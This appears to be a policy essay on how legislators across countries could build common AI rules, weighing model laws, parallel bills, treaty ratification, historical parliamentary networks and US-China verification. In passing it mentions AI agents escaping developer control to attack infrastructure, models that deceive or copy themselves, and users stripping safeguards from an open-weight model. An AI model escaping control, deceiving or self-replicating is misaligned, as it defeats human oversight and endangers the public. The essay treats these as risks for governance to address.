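The Pan-African Parliament, an assembly of the African Union, has no AI model law. Tafanana Zhou, a Zimbabwean member, urged it to write one as a reference point for national laws (Maponga, *Zim legislator urges PAP to develop AI model law*). Bahdja Lammali, who heads the committee that covers science and technology, also saw a need for a dedicated legislative instrument (ITWeb Africa, *African Parliament advocates for ethical AI governance*). But the three model laws that the parliament had launched by 1 August 2026 concern gender equality, labour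 migration and soil management (MyJoyOnline, 2026).

The parliament's legal position is also weak. A 2014 protocol would make it the African Union's legislative organ, with power to propose model laws on subjects that heads of state choose or approve. A simple majority of member states, 28 of 55, must ratify the protocol. Five had done so by September 2017, according to the African Union, though that count is old. The parliament evidently doesn't need the protocol to publish model laws, because it has just launched three.

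### Parallel bills

Legislators can also act without an international body, starting with as few as two or three legislatures. They agree on a clause, and each introduces it at home as a bill or as an amendment to another legislator's bill. A committee then examines it, the chamber votes, and the clause binds developers in every country where it becomes law.

The result would be an example of regulatory interoperability, which Faveri and colleagues define as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. They point out that copying rules simplifies matters for companies but entrenches existing rules. If legislators in five countries adopt the same poor test, it will be harder to replace than if one country had tried it first.

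If legislators want their laws to match, the texts must set exactly the same threshold for when a rule applies. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on AI systems that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Lawmaking and Oversight*, a handout based on IPU data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have been above the European threshold but below the American one, even though politicians on both sides could have said they regulated the most powerful models.

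Legislatures that pass parallel bills tend to end up with different rules, even when they are on friendly terms. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on frontier AI after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, but the two states still set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Differences between South Korea, Canada and Brazil are likely to be larger, because those countries have less in common than two American states, which share a language, a federal constitution and many of the same companies.

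The sponsors can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which parts of their laws must match. For frontier models, these might be the threshold, the list of dangerous capabilities and the form of the test report. Each parliament could then choose its own regulator and penalties. No outside body would stop a parliament from changing the shared parts after its law passed, so the sponsors would have to keep comparing their laws.

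A bill that fails can still be useful, because another government may take up its text. Opposition members can also introduce bills, which is an advantage over treaties. But they seldom control the legislative timetable, so even a bill that perfectly matches those in other countries can go undebated.

### Ratification of an existing treaty

Legislators who campaign for ratification of a treaty do not have to draft a text, because governments have already agreed on one. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the obvious candidate. It obliges parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses, and must provide remedies for human rights violations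 that result from AI. Parties need not apply any of this to activities that protect their national security.

The words "where appropriate" could let parties apply different standards. One party could require independent tests of every frontier model, another could decide that its developers' own checks were enough, and both could argue that they had complied. Parties must report on what they have done to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The convention does not create a court to settle disagreements about compliance.

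The route to a binding obligation is longer than the signing ceremony suggests:

1. A government signs the convention.
2. In most countries it submits the text to the legislature, with any changes to national law that it thinks necessary.
3. The legislature approves or refuses.
4. The government deposits a document of ratification with the Council of Europe.
5. After the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month that follows a three-month wait.

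If the fifth arrived on 15 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

Ten of the convention's 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024. By October 2026, only the EU had ratified it. The convention still needed four more ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, since the EU is not a member.

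Those three will probably have to come from outside the EU. The EU's institutions treated the convention as a matter for the EU alone, so its 27 member states are unlikely to ratify separately. A motion in the French or German parliament would do little to bring the convention into force, whereas one in the British, Norwegian, Swiss or Ukrainian parliament could matter a lot.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of individual legislators that previously campaigned for countries to join the International Criminal Court, began a campaign on AI in March 2025. Such a network is well suited to helping a treaty move from signature to ratification, because treaties often stall at this stage from lack of attention rather than opposition. A member can ask a minister when the government will ratify, request a committee hearing on the text, or offer an opposition party's votes so that the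 government need not fear defeat. Once the treaty is in force, the same member can compare the government's report with what its regulators do.

The EU's ratification is weak evidence that the campaign works. Before the campaign began, the EU had already signed the treaty and adopted the AI Act, its main means of carrying out the treaty. Ratification by a government that had shown no interest until its legislators asked about the treaty would be better evidence.

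The convention also has a limited reach. The United States signed it under President Biden, but a later president would probably need a two-thirds Senate vote to ratify it. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the convention takes effect, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. A successful campaign could produce shared obligations among many democracies, but not soon between the United States and China, which build most of the leading models.

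### Telling the government to negotiate, or accepting foreign tests

Legislators can also pass a domestic statute to change what their government does abroad. The simplest version orders ministers to seek an agreement. It binds the government as soon as it passes, at least formally, but it has no effect on foreign developers unless other countries agree or the statute also controls access to the domestic market.

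Section 609, a US law of 1989 on shrimp fishing, required the secretary of state to start negotiations on protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. It also banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles, unless the exporting country had a comparable protection programme. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the instruction to negotiate, on the ground that under the Constitution Congress could not order the president to open talks with other countries.

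The import ban had more force. The United States concluded a turtle convention with other countries in the Americas in 1996 but made much less effort to negotiate with several Asian exporters. The exporters complained to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had discriminated against them, partly because of this difference in effort. The judges later accepted a revised policy, after the United States had made serious efforts to reach an agreement with the Asian countries.

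An AI statute could copy the design by closing the country's market to frontier models that had not passed a comparable safety test, while the government offered talks to every country with a frontier developer. The country would need a large market, because a small country that tried this might just lose access to the models.

The other version is mutual recognition, in which the legislature lets a regulator rely on a foreign test or inspection. The regulator checks whether the foreign testers are good enough, and the two governments sign an agreement. A company then needs one test instead of two. The EU's AI Act already allows testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk systems for the European market. Those bodies would still apply the EU's requirements, so the agreement shares the work of testing but doesn't make the two sides' rules alike.

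Checking whether another country's inspectors are reliable can take years, even in a field as old and well understood as drug factory inspection. In 2012 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, to rely on foreign inspections of drug factories. The United States and the EU reached an agreement in 2017, and the FDA finished assessing the inspectorates in the EU's 28 member states in July 2019, seven years after the statute.

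The software that reads chest scans could follow a similar path, since regulators can agree on what counts as a correct reading. For frontier models, the regulator would have to trust that a foreign team had chosen the right dangerous tasks to test and tried hard enough to make the model perform them. Joint tests on the same model would be a sensible start. If the two countries' teams kept reaching the same verdict, each legislature would have grounds to accept the other country's results.

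### Rules that spread without an agreement

Rules can spread across borders even if legislators never meet. For example, companies that want to sell in the EU follow its rules elsewhere too, because making one product is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article of that title.

Whether a developer applies a European rule worldwide depends on whether doing so costs less than making a separate European version. Suppose a separate version of a model would cost €20 million a year, and applying the rule worldwide would cost €5 million. The developer would save €15 million by applying it everywhere. If the costs were reversed, the developer would build two versions, and customers outside Europe would not benefit from the rule.

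A duty to test a frontier model before release should spread easily to other countries, because the developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a test required by one country covers the model sold in all of them. A duty to label AI-generated pictures may stay local, because a company can switch labels on and off by country. Companies can also release a product late in a country with strict rules, or not release it there at all.

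Legislatures also copy one another. Chile's AI bill grew out of a comparative study that took UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's model into account, according to IPU (2025). Even texts that come out of dialogue contain copied material. Parlatino adapted a clause on codes of conduct for vulnerable people from the EU's act, and built much of its model law on UNESCO's recommendation and European guidelines. A Chilean statute could therefore closely resemble the Parlatino model without being based on it, because both draw on the same sources.

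Kazakhstan's statute also has mixed origins. Nemko Digital, a company that tests AI products, saw clear influence from the EU's AI Act in the draft. But the bill's definition of AI closely matches the one Russia's national AI strategy has used since 2024. The Mazhilis's *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025) defines AI as an ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results that equal or exceed those of human intellectual activity. Legislators could have taken this wording directly from Russia or through the CIS assembly.

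An assembly may also base a regional model law on one country's bill. In June 2009 the lower house of Russia's parliament gave first approval to a bill on protecting children from harmful information. That December the CIS assembly adopted a model law with the same name that developed the bill's ideas (Richter, 2010, *Commonwealth of Independent States*). Any country that later enacted the model law was in a sense copying Russia, although the assembly helped spread the text.

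Four kinds of evidence can help to separate the effect of dialogue from imitation and market pressure:

- **Dates.** A bill that legislators introduced before a meeting cannot be the meeting's result, though later amendments can be.
- **Wording.** An unusual phrase or an error that appears only in the joint text and the national law is strong evidence of copying. A shared commitment to transparency is weak evidence, because nearly every AI text has one.
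- **Testimony.** Sponsors and committee reports sometimes name their sources. They are most credible when they credit a body to which they do not belong.
- **Comparison.** If members of an assembly adopt a rule much more often than similar countries outside it, dialogue becomes a likelier explanation. If both groups adopt it at the same rate, the cause is probably something that affects them all, such as the size of the EU's market.

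Companies' behaviour needs a separate check. A developer that runs the same safety test both in countries that require it and in countries that don't is probably following its largest market or its own policy. If it starts testing in a country only after that country's parliament passes a jointly drafted clause, the legislators' work is much more likely to be the reason.

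## Do the historical cases support the idea?

The historical cases support a modest version of the idea. Networks of legislators have put proposals to governments early and helped their members pass laws at home. There is much less evidence that countries adopted a rule because of a network, and most of that evidence comes from the networks themselves.

For these cases, the earlier checks on dates, comparison and companies' behaviour come down to three questions:

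1. Did the legislators agree on their text before governments agreed on theirs?
2. Did countries with active members adopt the rule sooner than similar countries without them?
3. Did the rule change anyone's conduct?

The comparison between countries is the most informative of these because it is closest to an experiment, but it is easy to get wrong. Politicians who care about climate change are more likely to join a climate network, so their countries might have passed climate laws early even without one. A fair comparison would need countries whose politicians cared equally about climate change before some of them joined.

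| Case | Legislators first? | Active countries sooner? | Conduct changed? | Who credits the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPU and the Hague arbitration court, 1889–1907 | Yes, by four years | No useful comparison | A little | The IPU; a historian, for a smaller part |
| GLOBE and national climate laws, from 1991 | No, governments' treaties came first | Unknown | Yes, climate laws cut emissions | Mainly GLOBE |
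| Parliamentarians for Global Action and the International Criminal Court, from 1989 | Yes, as a campaign | Unknown | National laws changed; the effect on crimes is unclear | Mainly the network; the court's member states call it a partner |
| International Grand Committee on Disinformation, from 2018 | No | Unknown | No clear sign | Some campaigners |

### The IPU and the Hague court

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) first campaigned for arbitration, in which two countries let a neutral tribunal settle a dispute that might otherwise lead to war. Legislators from nine countries held the first meeting in Paris in 1889, according to the IPU's *Historical focus*. At a conference in Brussels in 1895, they adopted a plan for an international arbitration tribunal. The next year, the British MP Philip Stanhope asked in Parliament whether the government had received the plan from the conference's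 president, the Belgian senator Édouard Descamps (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 August 1896 vol 44 c728*).

In July 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed on a convention that created the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The legislators had produced their text four years earlier, and one of its main advocates, Descamps, took part in the negotiations as a Belgian delegate, according to Nobel Prize's *Nomination for Nobel Peace Prize*. Albert Gobat, the IPU's secretary-general, declared in his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Hague Conventions of July 29, 1899* (1906), that no one could deny that the IPU's efforts had brought the conference about.

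That claim is too strong. *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015) traces the conference to Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, who had been reading about the ruinous cost of future wars. Many European diplomats suspected that he mainly wanted relief from an arms race Russia could not afford. Russia had no parliament then, so no Russian legislator could have pressed him. The IPU had at least tried to reach his government. In 1896 it opened its membership to countries without a constitution, and Gobat told the Russian ambassador in Berne about the change in person.

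Governments also had their own plans for a court. The US secretary of state, John Hay, told his delegates to propose a permanent tribunal modelled on the Supreme Court, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*. Britain's chief delegate, Julian Pauncefote, brought an arbitration scheme too. He had signed an arbitration treaty with the United States in 1897.

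Legislators contributed to that treaty mostly through votes at home. According to US diplomatic records published by the Office of the Historian, the talks resulted from resolutions in favour of arbitration, including one from the House of Commons that President Cleveland put before Congress in December 1893. The US Senate then rejected the treaty.

The IPU's clearest success came in 1904, when a delegation asked President Theodore Roosevelt to call a second conference at The Hague. On 21 October, Hay invited governments to one. Hucker confirms that the IPU lobbied Roosevelt, although an American conference on arbitration also lobbied him that year. The conference met in 1907 and revised the convention.

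The court had little effect on how governments behaved, because they did not have to use it. In 1902 a French delegate to the 1899 conference warned Roosevelt that it was failing through inertia. Gobat admitted in 1906 that the convention had prevented neither the Boer War nor the Russo-Japanese War. By then only Denmark, the Netherlands and Italy had signed treaties that committed them to arbitrate practically all disputes, although other countries had signed many narrower ones. EHNE, an encyclopedia of European history, describes the court as still active.

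Advocates of legislators' networks can fairly argue that the IPU kept a good idea under discussion until governments were ready for it. But the court that governments adopted committed them to almost nothing, since each could decline to use it whenever the stakes were high. An AI safety test that developers could decline in the same way would be of little use, because they could skip it for the models most likely to fail.

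### GLOBE and national climate laws

GLOBE is an environmental network of legislators whose founders in 1991 included the American politicians Al Gore and John Kerry. GLOBE Legislators' *Climate Change Laws of the World* (2025) claims that GLOBE's members played a "central role" in creating the world's climate laws. It counts 54 climate laws and policies in 1997, 426 in 2009, 804 at the end of 2014 and more than 5,000 by 2025.

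These figures show that climate laws spread, but not why. They probably also overstate the recent growth, since the 2014 count covered 99 countries and the latest one covers the whole world.

Governments set the overall climate policy first. They agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992 and, in 1997, the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries. GLOBE's members later agreed on a set of "legislative principles on climate change". They then had existing laws surveyed to find gaps and good practice, according to Trellis' *GLOBE Climate Legislation Study*. GLOBE was therefore mostly helping national parliaments act on a problem that governments had already taken up.

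The network lists its own successes in Global Issues' *How Climate Legislation Can Help to Enable a Global Climate Deal* (2014). They include laws in South Korea and Micronesia, and Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which it says members "shaped and strengthened". Mexico's General Law on Climate Change of 2012 is a better test because several outsiders have also described how it came about.

Mexican legislators from different parties had proposed at least four competing drafts of a climate bill. According to GLOBE's account in Climate Home News' *Mexico’s climate change laws*, the "key breakthrough" was a meeting that GLOBE convened in October 2011. John Prescott, a former British deputy prime minister, addressed the meeting, and the sponsors agreed to merge their drafts. The Senate approved the merged bill on 6 December.

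For *Mexico's General Law on Climate Change*, Averchenkova and Guzman Luna (2018) interviewed 15 officials, politicians and other experts. One of them also recalled that the sponsors settled on a single draft in late 2011, but said this followed a visit by British officials. That may well be the same event. Other interviewees emphasised the Senate's initiative, the example of Britain's act, and Mexico's wish to show leadership at home after it hosted the UN climate summit in 2010.

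Several others can claim some of the credit. WRI's *Mexico passes groundbreaking climate and transport bill* says that EMBARQ Mexico, a transport organisation, "played a major role in shaping the law". Climate Scorecard's *Mexico Emissions Reduction Policy* traces the law to a bill from Senator Alberto Cárdenas and 28 colleagues. These accounts are compatible, since supporters and opponents held more than 200 meetings about the law and each organisation naturally focuses on the ones it arranged.

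GLOBE's most plausible contribution was to bring rivals together when most of them already wanted a law. A network could play the same narrow but useful role for a parliament with several competing AI bills.

The law itself had mixed results. Its emissions targets were only aspirational, it set no penalties for agencies that ignored it, and its climate fund received little money. But it made a 2015 energy law easier to negotiate, and that law made one of the earlier aspirations compulsory, requiring 35% of electricity to come from clean sources by 2024.

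### Why did climate laws spread?

Statistics can show whether Mexico was typical. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, analysed 419 climate laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012. They counted the laws that each country passed in each year, which gave them about 1,400 observations. They then estimated how the count changed with three international factors, after adjusting for national conditions such as income and democracy:

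- **Laws elsewhere.** Countries passed more climate laws when other countries had already passed more. The researchers call this policy diffusion, and say their data cannot show whether it works through learning or peer pressure.
- **Hosting a summit.** A country that hosted the annual UN climate conference passed about twice as many laws as expected in that year and the next two.
- **The Kyoto Protocol.** Legislation increased in the countries to which the treaty gave binding targets, but not in the others. From 2006 to 2009, the first group averaged 0.87 laws a year and the second 0.5.

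The result for summits is fairly convincing. Countries might volunteer to host when they already have laws on the way, so the researchers also looked at the two years before each summit and found no significant increase.

The result for laws passed elsewhere is weaker than it looks. The model adjusts for anything that affected all countries in a given year, but within a year the number of laws passed elsewhere differs only slightly between countries, because each country's own laws are left out of its count. The estimate could therefore partly reflect countries with many laws slowing down, rather than countries with few laws copying others. Among developing countries alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

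Other research gives more weight to governments. Climate Policy's *National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018) summarises a study that found national action spread at about the same time as landmark international agreements, and that talks around the 2009 Copenhagen Accord strongly shaped legislation. Domestic politics also mattered. In *The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (2015), Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins found that democracies were less likely to pass climate laws just before an election, and that a strong executive helped such laws pass.

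Fankhauser and colleagues did not test whether countries with active GLOBE members legislated sooner, even though their data came from joint work with GLOBE. Researchers would have much better evidence than a worldwide total if they compared each country's record before and after its national group became active with the record of similar countries that had no group.

There is good evidence that the laws themselves changed conduct. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and estimates that each new law cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. Acts of parliament, and countries with a strong rule of law, accounted for most of the effect. So a network that did cause a few additional statutes would have achieved something,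 even if each one was modest.

### Parliamentarians for Global Action and the International Criminal Court

Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA), the network that now campaigns for countries to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, spent decades campaigning for the International Criminal Court. It began promoting a permanent court in 1989, and governments agreed on the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998.

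The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications to take effect. It passed that number on 11 April 2002, less than four years after governments adopted it, and the court came into being on 1 July. Parliamentarians for Global Action (2002) attributed this speed "in large part" to its own work, and pointed out that other treaties often take decades.

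Parliamentarians for Global Action (PGA, 2010) later told the court's member states that its members had contributed to 68 ratifications of the treaty, and to laws that put it into effect in more than 25 countries. According to the same speech, 79 UN members had not yet joined, which left 113 that had. PGA was therefore claiming a part in about 60% of the ratifications.

"Contributed" could mean anything from drafting a bill to asking a minister one question. Some of PGA's claims are more specific, so they are easier to check. For example, the speech mentioned a bill that two PGA members introduced in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Parliamentary records normally name a bill's sponsors, so an outsider could confirm this without relying on PGA.

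The ratifications are harder to assess, as El Salvador's case shows. Parliamentarians for Global Action worked on the country's membership from 2002 until it joined in March 2016. The campaign may have been decisive, but because it continued until El Salvador joined, it would appear to have succeeded whatever changed the government's mind.

To test whether PGA influenced ratification, researchers could take the dates on which its members tabled questions, motions or bills, and check whether ratification came sooner afterwards than in similar countries where members had done nothing. Comparing countries with and without members would not help much. PGA had 1,300 members in 130 countries in 2010, about two-thirds of the world's countries, so it would have had members in most of the ratifying countries even if it had no influence.

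A 2024 report to the Assembly of States Parties, which represents the court's member countries, named PGA as a partner in efforts to expand membership. It also named the Coalition for the ICC, an alliance of campaign groups. The report confirms that PGA took part, but it doesn't show how many countries PGA persuaded.

The effect on conduct is harder still to judge. In its 2010 speech, PGA predicted that the court's investigation in Kenya would deter violence at future elections, and credited its members with helping to pass Kenya's law on the court in 2008. Later in the month of the speech, Kenya's parliament passed a motion calling on the government to leave the court. Kenya stayed in, but a network's members can evidently help to pass a law and then lose a vote on the same subject once it threatens powerful people at home.

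By October 2024 the court had 125 member countries, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. The United States, China and Russia are not among them. Advocates can point out that the court opened without them. That matters a great deal for a treaty on war crimes, but it would be a weaker argument for a treaty on frontier AI, because the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China.

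### The International Grand Committee on Disinformation

The Grand Committee is the case most similar to AI, because its members wanted to regulate a few large technology companies that operated in all their countries. It first met on 27 November 2018, in London. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentarians from across the world to question Richard Allan of Facebook* (2018), the session brought together 24 members of nine parliaments to question Allan, a Facebook vice president. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined to come, and the committee could not compel him.

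Members of the International Grand Committee signed a declaration of five principles. One was that law on the internet "must derive from globally agreed principles", according to The IT Law Wiki's *International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy*. The declaration set no duty that a regulator could enforce. Techdirt called it useless in *Pompous 'International Grand Committee' Signs Useless But Equally Pompous 'Declaration On Principles* (2018).

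Governments had started acting before the committee did. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of the Communication "Tackling online disinformation"* (2018), published within two weeks of the London meeting, described how the Commission was carrying out a policy it had adopted earlier.

The committee became more specific in Dublin a year later, when it recommended a moratorium on false or misleading political advertisements aimed at narrow groups of users. Individual legislators from Ireland, Australia, Estonia, Finland, Singapore, the UK and the US also signed a set of principles, according to the Parliament of Australia's *International Grand Committee meets in Dublin and agrees principles*. The Irish parliament's announcement, *International Grand Committee on Disinformation and ‘Fake News’ proposes moratorium* (2019), describes the signatories as seven countries, which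 makes the agreement sound weightier than it was.

Of the nine countries in London, only Ireland, Singapore and the UK took part again. Elections and travel may explain some of the absences. Still, a group will find it hard to develop a common standard if two-thirds of the countries behind its first text are missing from its second.

Marc Rotenberg, president of the privacy group EPIC, called the Dublin principles "an important step forward" in EPIC's *International Committee Adopts Resolution on Regulation of Social Media* (2019), but added that the committee would need to do more to protect elections. Getting an American signatory was also an achievement, given that Congress had left the IPU two decades earlier.

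It is hard to find a company that changed its conduct because of the committee. On 30 October 2019, Twitter announced that it would stop running political advertisements, but this was a week before the Dublin meeting, so the moratorium proposed there cannot have been the reason. The committee's earlier hearings may have added to the pressure on Twitter, but journalists, regulators and the approaching American presidential election also added to it.

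The committee had no permanent organisation to follow up its recommendations. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The International Grand Committee on Platform Governance* calls it an ad hoc group and describes it in the past tense. The committee's most useful innovation was probably the joint hearing, because it is harder for companies to give different parliaments different answers when members of nine parliaments are in the same room.

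### Which features carry over to AI?

**Frontier AI has few producers**, which makes it more like the Grand Committee's subject than GLOBE's or PGA's. A climate law is useful in any country that has power stations, and each new member of the criminal court extends the territory where it can prosecute, so the number of participating countries is a reasonable first measure of success for both. It is a poor measure for frontier AI, because a hundred small countries could require safety tests and still depend on what a few American and Chinese companies chose to do. A joint hearing with the heads of those companies could achieve more than many ratifications.

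Hospital software is closer to the climate case because every country has hospitals. Legislators could adapt a good statute from abroad, as Mexican legislators did with Britain's climate act.

**The pace of change** is a greater problem for AI. The Hague court came ten years after the IPU's first meeting, and the criminal court opened 13 years after PGA started its campaign. Neither arbitration nor the definition of genocide changed much in those years, whereas a test for a frontier model can be out of date within a year or two. Mexico's two years of negotiation are a more realistic target. Legislators could also write the duty to test into law and let a regulator update the test.

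Summits might speed up AI legislation if AI follows the pattern Fankhauser and colleagues found for climate. The evidence so far is mixed. South Korea co-hosted an international AI summit in May 2024, and its National Assembly passed a broad AI law that December, although members had introduced AI bills well before the summit. Britain hosted the first such summit in November 2023, but members of its parliament were still asking for an AI bill almost three years later.

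The cases are least encouraging on **military value**. In all four, legislators failed to persuade the leading military powers to restrain a technology that those powers valued for war. At The Hague in 1899, governments accepted a voluntary court but rejected limits on armaments. Britain's War Office argued that better weapons made wars shorter and more humane, and officials who want AI for their armed forces could make a similar argument today. Climate laws and rules on political advertising did not require governments to give up anything their generals wanted.

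## Does rivalry over national security rule out common standards?

Rivalry makes common standards much harder to agree on for AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use, but it doesn't rule them out. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By late November they had not announced any rules on what developers must test, report or refrain from releasing.

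### Why rivalry might prevent agreement

A model that is good at finding security flaws in software can help a country protect its own computers or break into another country's. A government that delays such a model for safety reasons risks losing a military advantage to a rival that doesn't. In September 2026, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

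Recent events give this argument some support. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. About five months later, according to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Zhipu's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter it. The committee's chairman and a colleague added that a user could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic's decision may have given defenders five months to repair their software, but it did not prevent the public from getting a model with similar capabilities.

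Governments will also want to hide the safety test results that matter most to a common standard. A test for dangerous capabilities might measure how well a model can attack a power grid, for example, and a rival would learn from a full report what the model can do and which defences it defeats.

Compliance is also hard to see from outside. A country can promise that its laboratories will test every frontier model, then let them skip the tests or run easy ones. Its rival may suspect this and do the same, even if both began in good faith.

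### Why rivals might still agree

Some AI accidents would harm both the United States and China. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and one that escaped its developer's control could attack computers anywhere. In November 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans want them hacking theirs (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

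Chinese experts and officials have expressed similar fears. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. In one, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that many AI risks are international and that countries can best address them together.

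The collection shows that the concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to cover the whole debate.

The same Chinese committee also counts content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a security risk of AI, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". American legislators could not accept a common standard that included political censorship, so the two sides would have to limit an agreement to hazards they both recognise, such as a model that copies itself to other computers without permission.

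### A two-country example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two countries each decide whether to comply with a safety standard or race ahead without it. Complying lowers a country's payoff by 2. If only one country complies, it also loses an advantage of 5, which its rival gains. Each country's compliance reduces the expected loss from accidents by 5 for both countries.

If both comply, each avoids losses of 10 and gives up 2, for a net gain of 8. If only one complies, it avoids a loss of 5 but gives up 7, for a net loss of 2. Its rival also avoids a loss of 5 and gains the advantage of 5, for a net gain of 10.

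| | Country B complies | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A complies** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets −2, B gets 10 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 10, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Country A does better by racing, whatever B does, because 10 is more than 8 and 0 is more than −2. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 0, although they could have had 8 each if neither had raced.

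Now suppose that the accidents are worse, so each country's compliance spares both countries a loss of 10.

| | Country B complies | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A complies** | A gets 18, B gets 18 | A gets 3, B gets 15 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 15, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each country now does better by complying, whatever the other does. This is true whenever the spared loss is above 7, which is the cost of complying plus the advantage a country gives up by complying alone. Neither country then needs a treaty, because its own safety is reason enough to comply. If the spared loss is between 1 and 7, both would gain from an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it.

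The two sides can therefore accept the same reasoning but disagree about the numbers. Someone who thinks AI will decide the next war would put the advantage far above 5, while someone who expects an uncontrolled agent to shut down hospitals in both countries would put the loss far above 7. Nobody can measure either figure well, but a serious accident would probably raise most governments' estimate of the loss.

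The advantage also depends on what the standards cover. Software that reads chest scans has almost no military value, so a country that tests it carefully gives up little to its rivals. Careful testing also protects that country's own patients, even if no other country does the same.

### What verification changes

Verification means checking that the other parties keep an agreement. In the first version of the example, suppose each country promises to comply as long as it believes the other is complying. Inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat before it gains its advantage. If they do, the other country starts racing too and both get 0.

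Now a country that cheats gets 10 if the inspectors miss it and 0 if they catch it. If they catch one cheat in five, cheating is worth 8 on average (80% of 10), the same as complying. If they catch more than that, complying is worth more. Inspection can therefore help even if inspectors miss most cheating.

The speed of inspections matters as much as their accuracy, because catching a rival's cheating only after it has gained an advantage does nothing to reduce the temptation to cheat. Inspections also don't create trust where there is none, since a country that expects its rival to race will still race.

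Some parts of AI development are easier to check than others:

- **Large data centres** are visible to satellites and use a lot of electricity, and governments can track sales of advanced chips. But an outsider can't tell from a building whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
- **Safety tests** leave records, which a laboratory could falsify. Inspectors would learn more by running their own tests at the developer's site, without taking a copy of the model.
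- **The released model** may differ from the one that passed. A developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the tested file, which would no longer match if anyone changed the model.
- **Secret use** inside a laboratory or an army is the hardest to check, because the model never reaches the public.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a rival can test them without asking permission. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most capable at cyber operations of any open-weight model yet released. China can't examine the leading American models in the same way, because their developers keep the weights secret. An agreement on checking would therefore require more from American companies than from Chinese companies that already publish their models' weights.

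### What American legislators asked for in September 2026

Groups in Congress sent the Trump administration four letters around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Yassamin Ansari's letter called for "a global framework", Gold reported. The other three focused on China.

On 18 September, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 colleagues wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They wanted shared safety standards and red lines with China, a permanent channel for emergencies, action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and talks between American and Chinese researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Ansari also signed the letter.

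Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, wrote to Trump on 23 September asking for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. They also called for "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agree, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators wanted Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to verify nuclear agreements. They added that Congress should not wait for China before strengthening rules at home.

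Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent for political agreement between rivals, but a less encouraging one for verification. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, which are large and hard to copy, whereas an AI model is a file that can be easily copied.

The fourth letter was the only one with a Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick, among its leaders. He and Tom Suozzi, a Democrat, sent it on 24 September with a working group of their bipartisan caucus. According to Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), they wanted closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, but also clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure.

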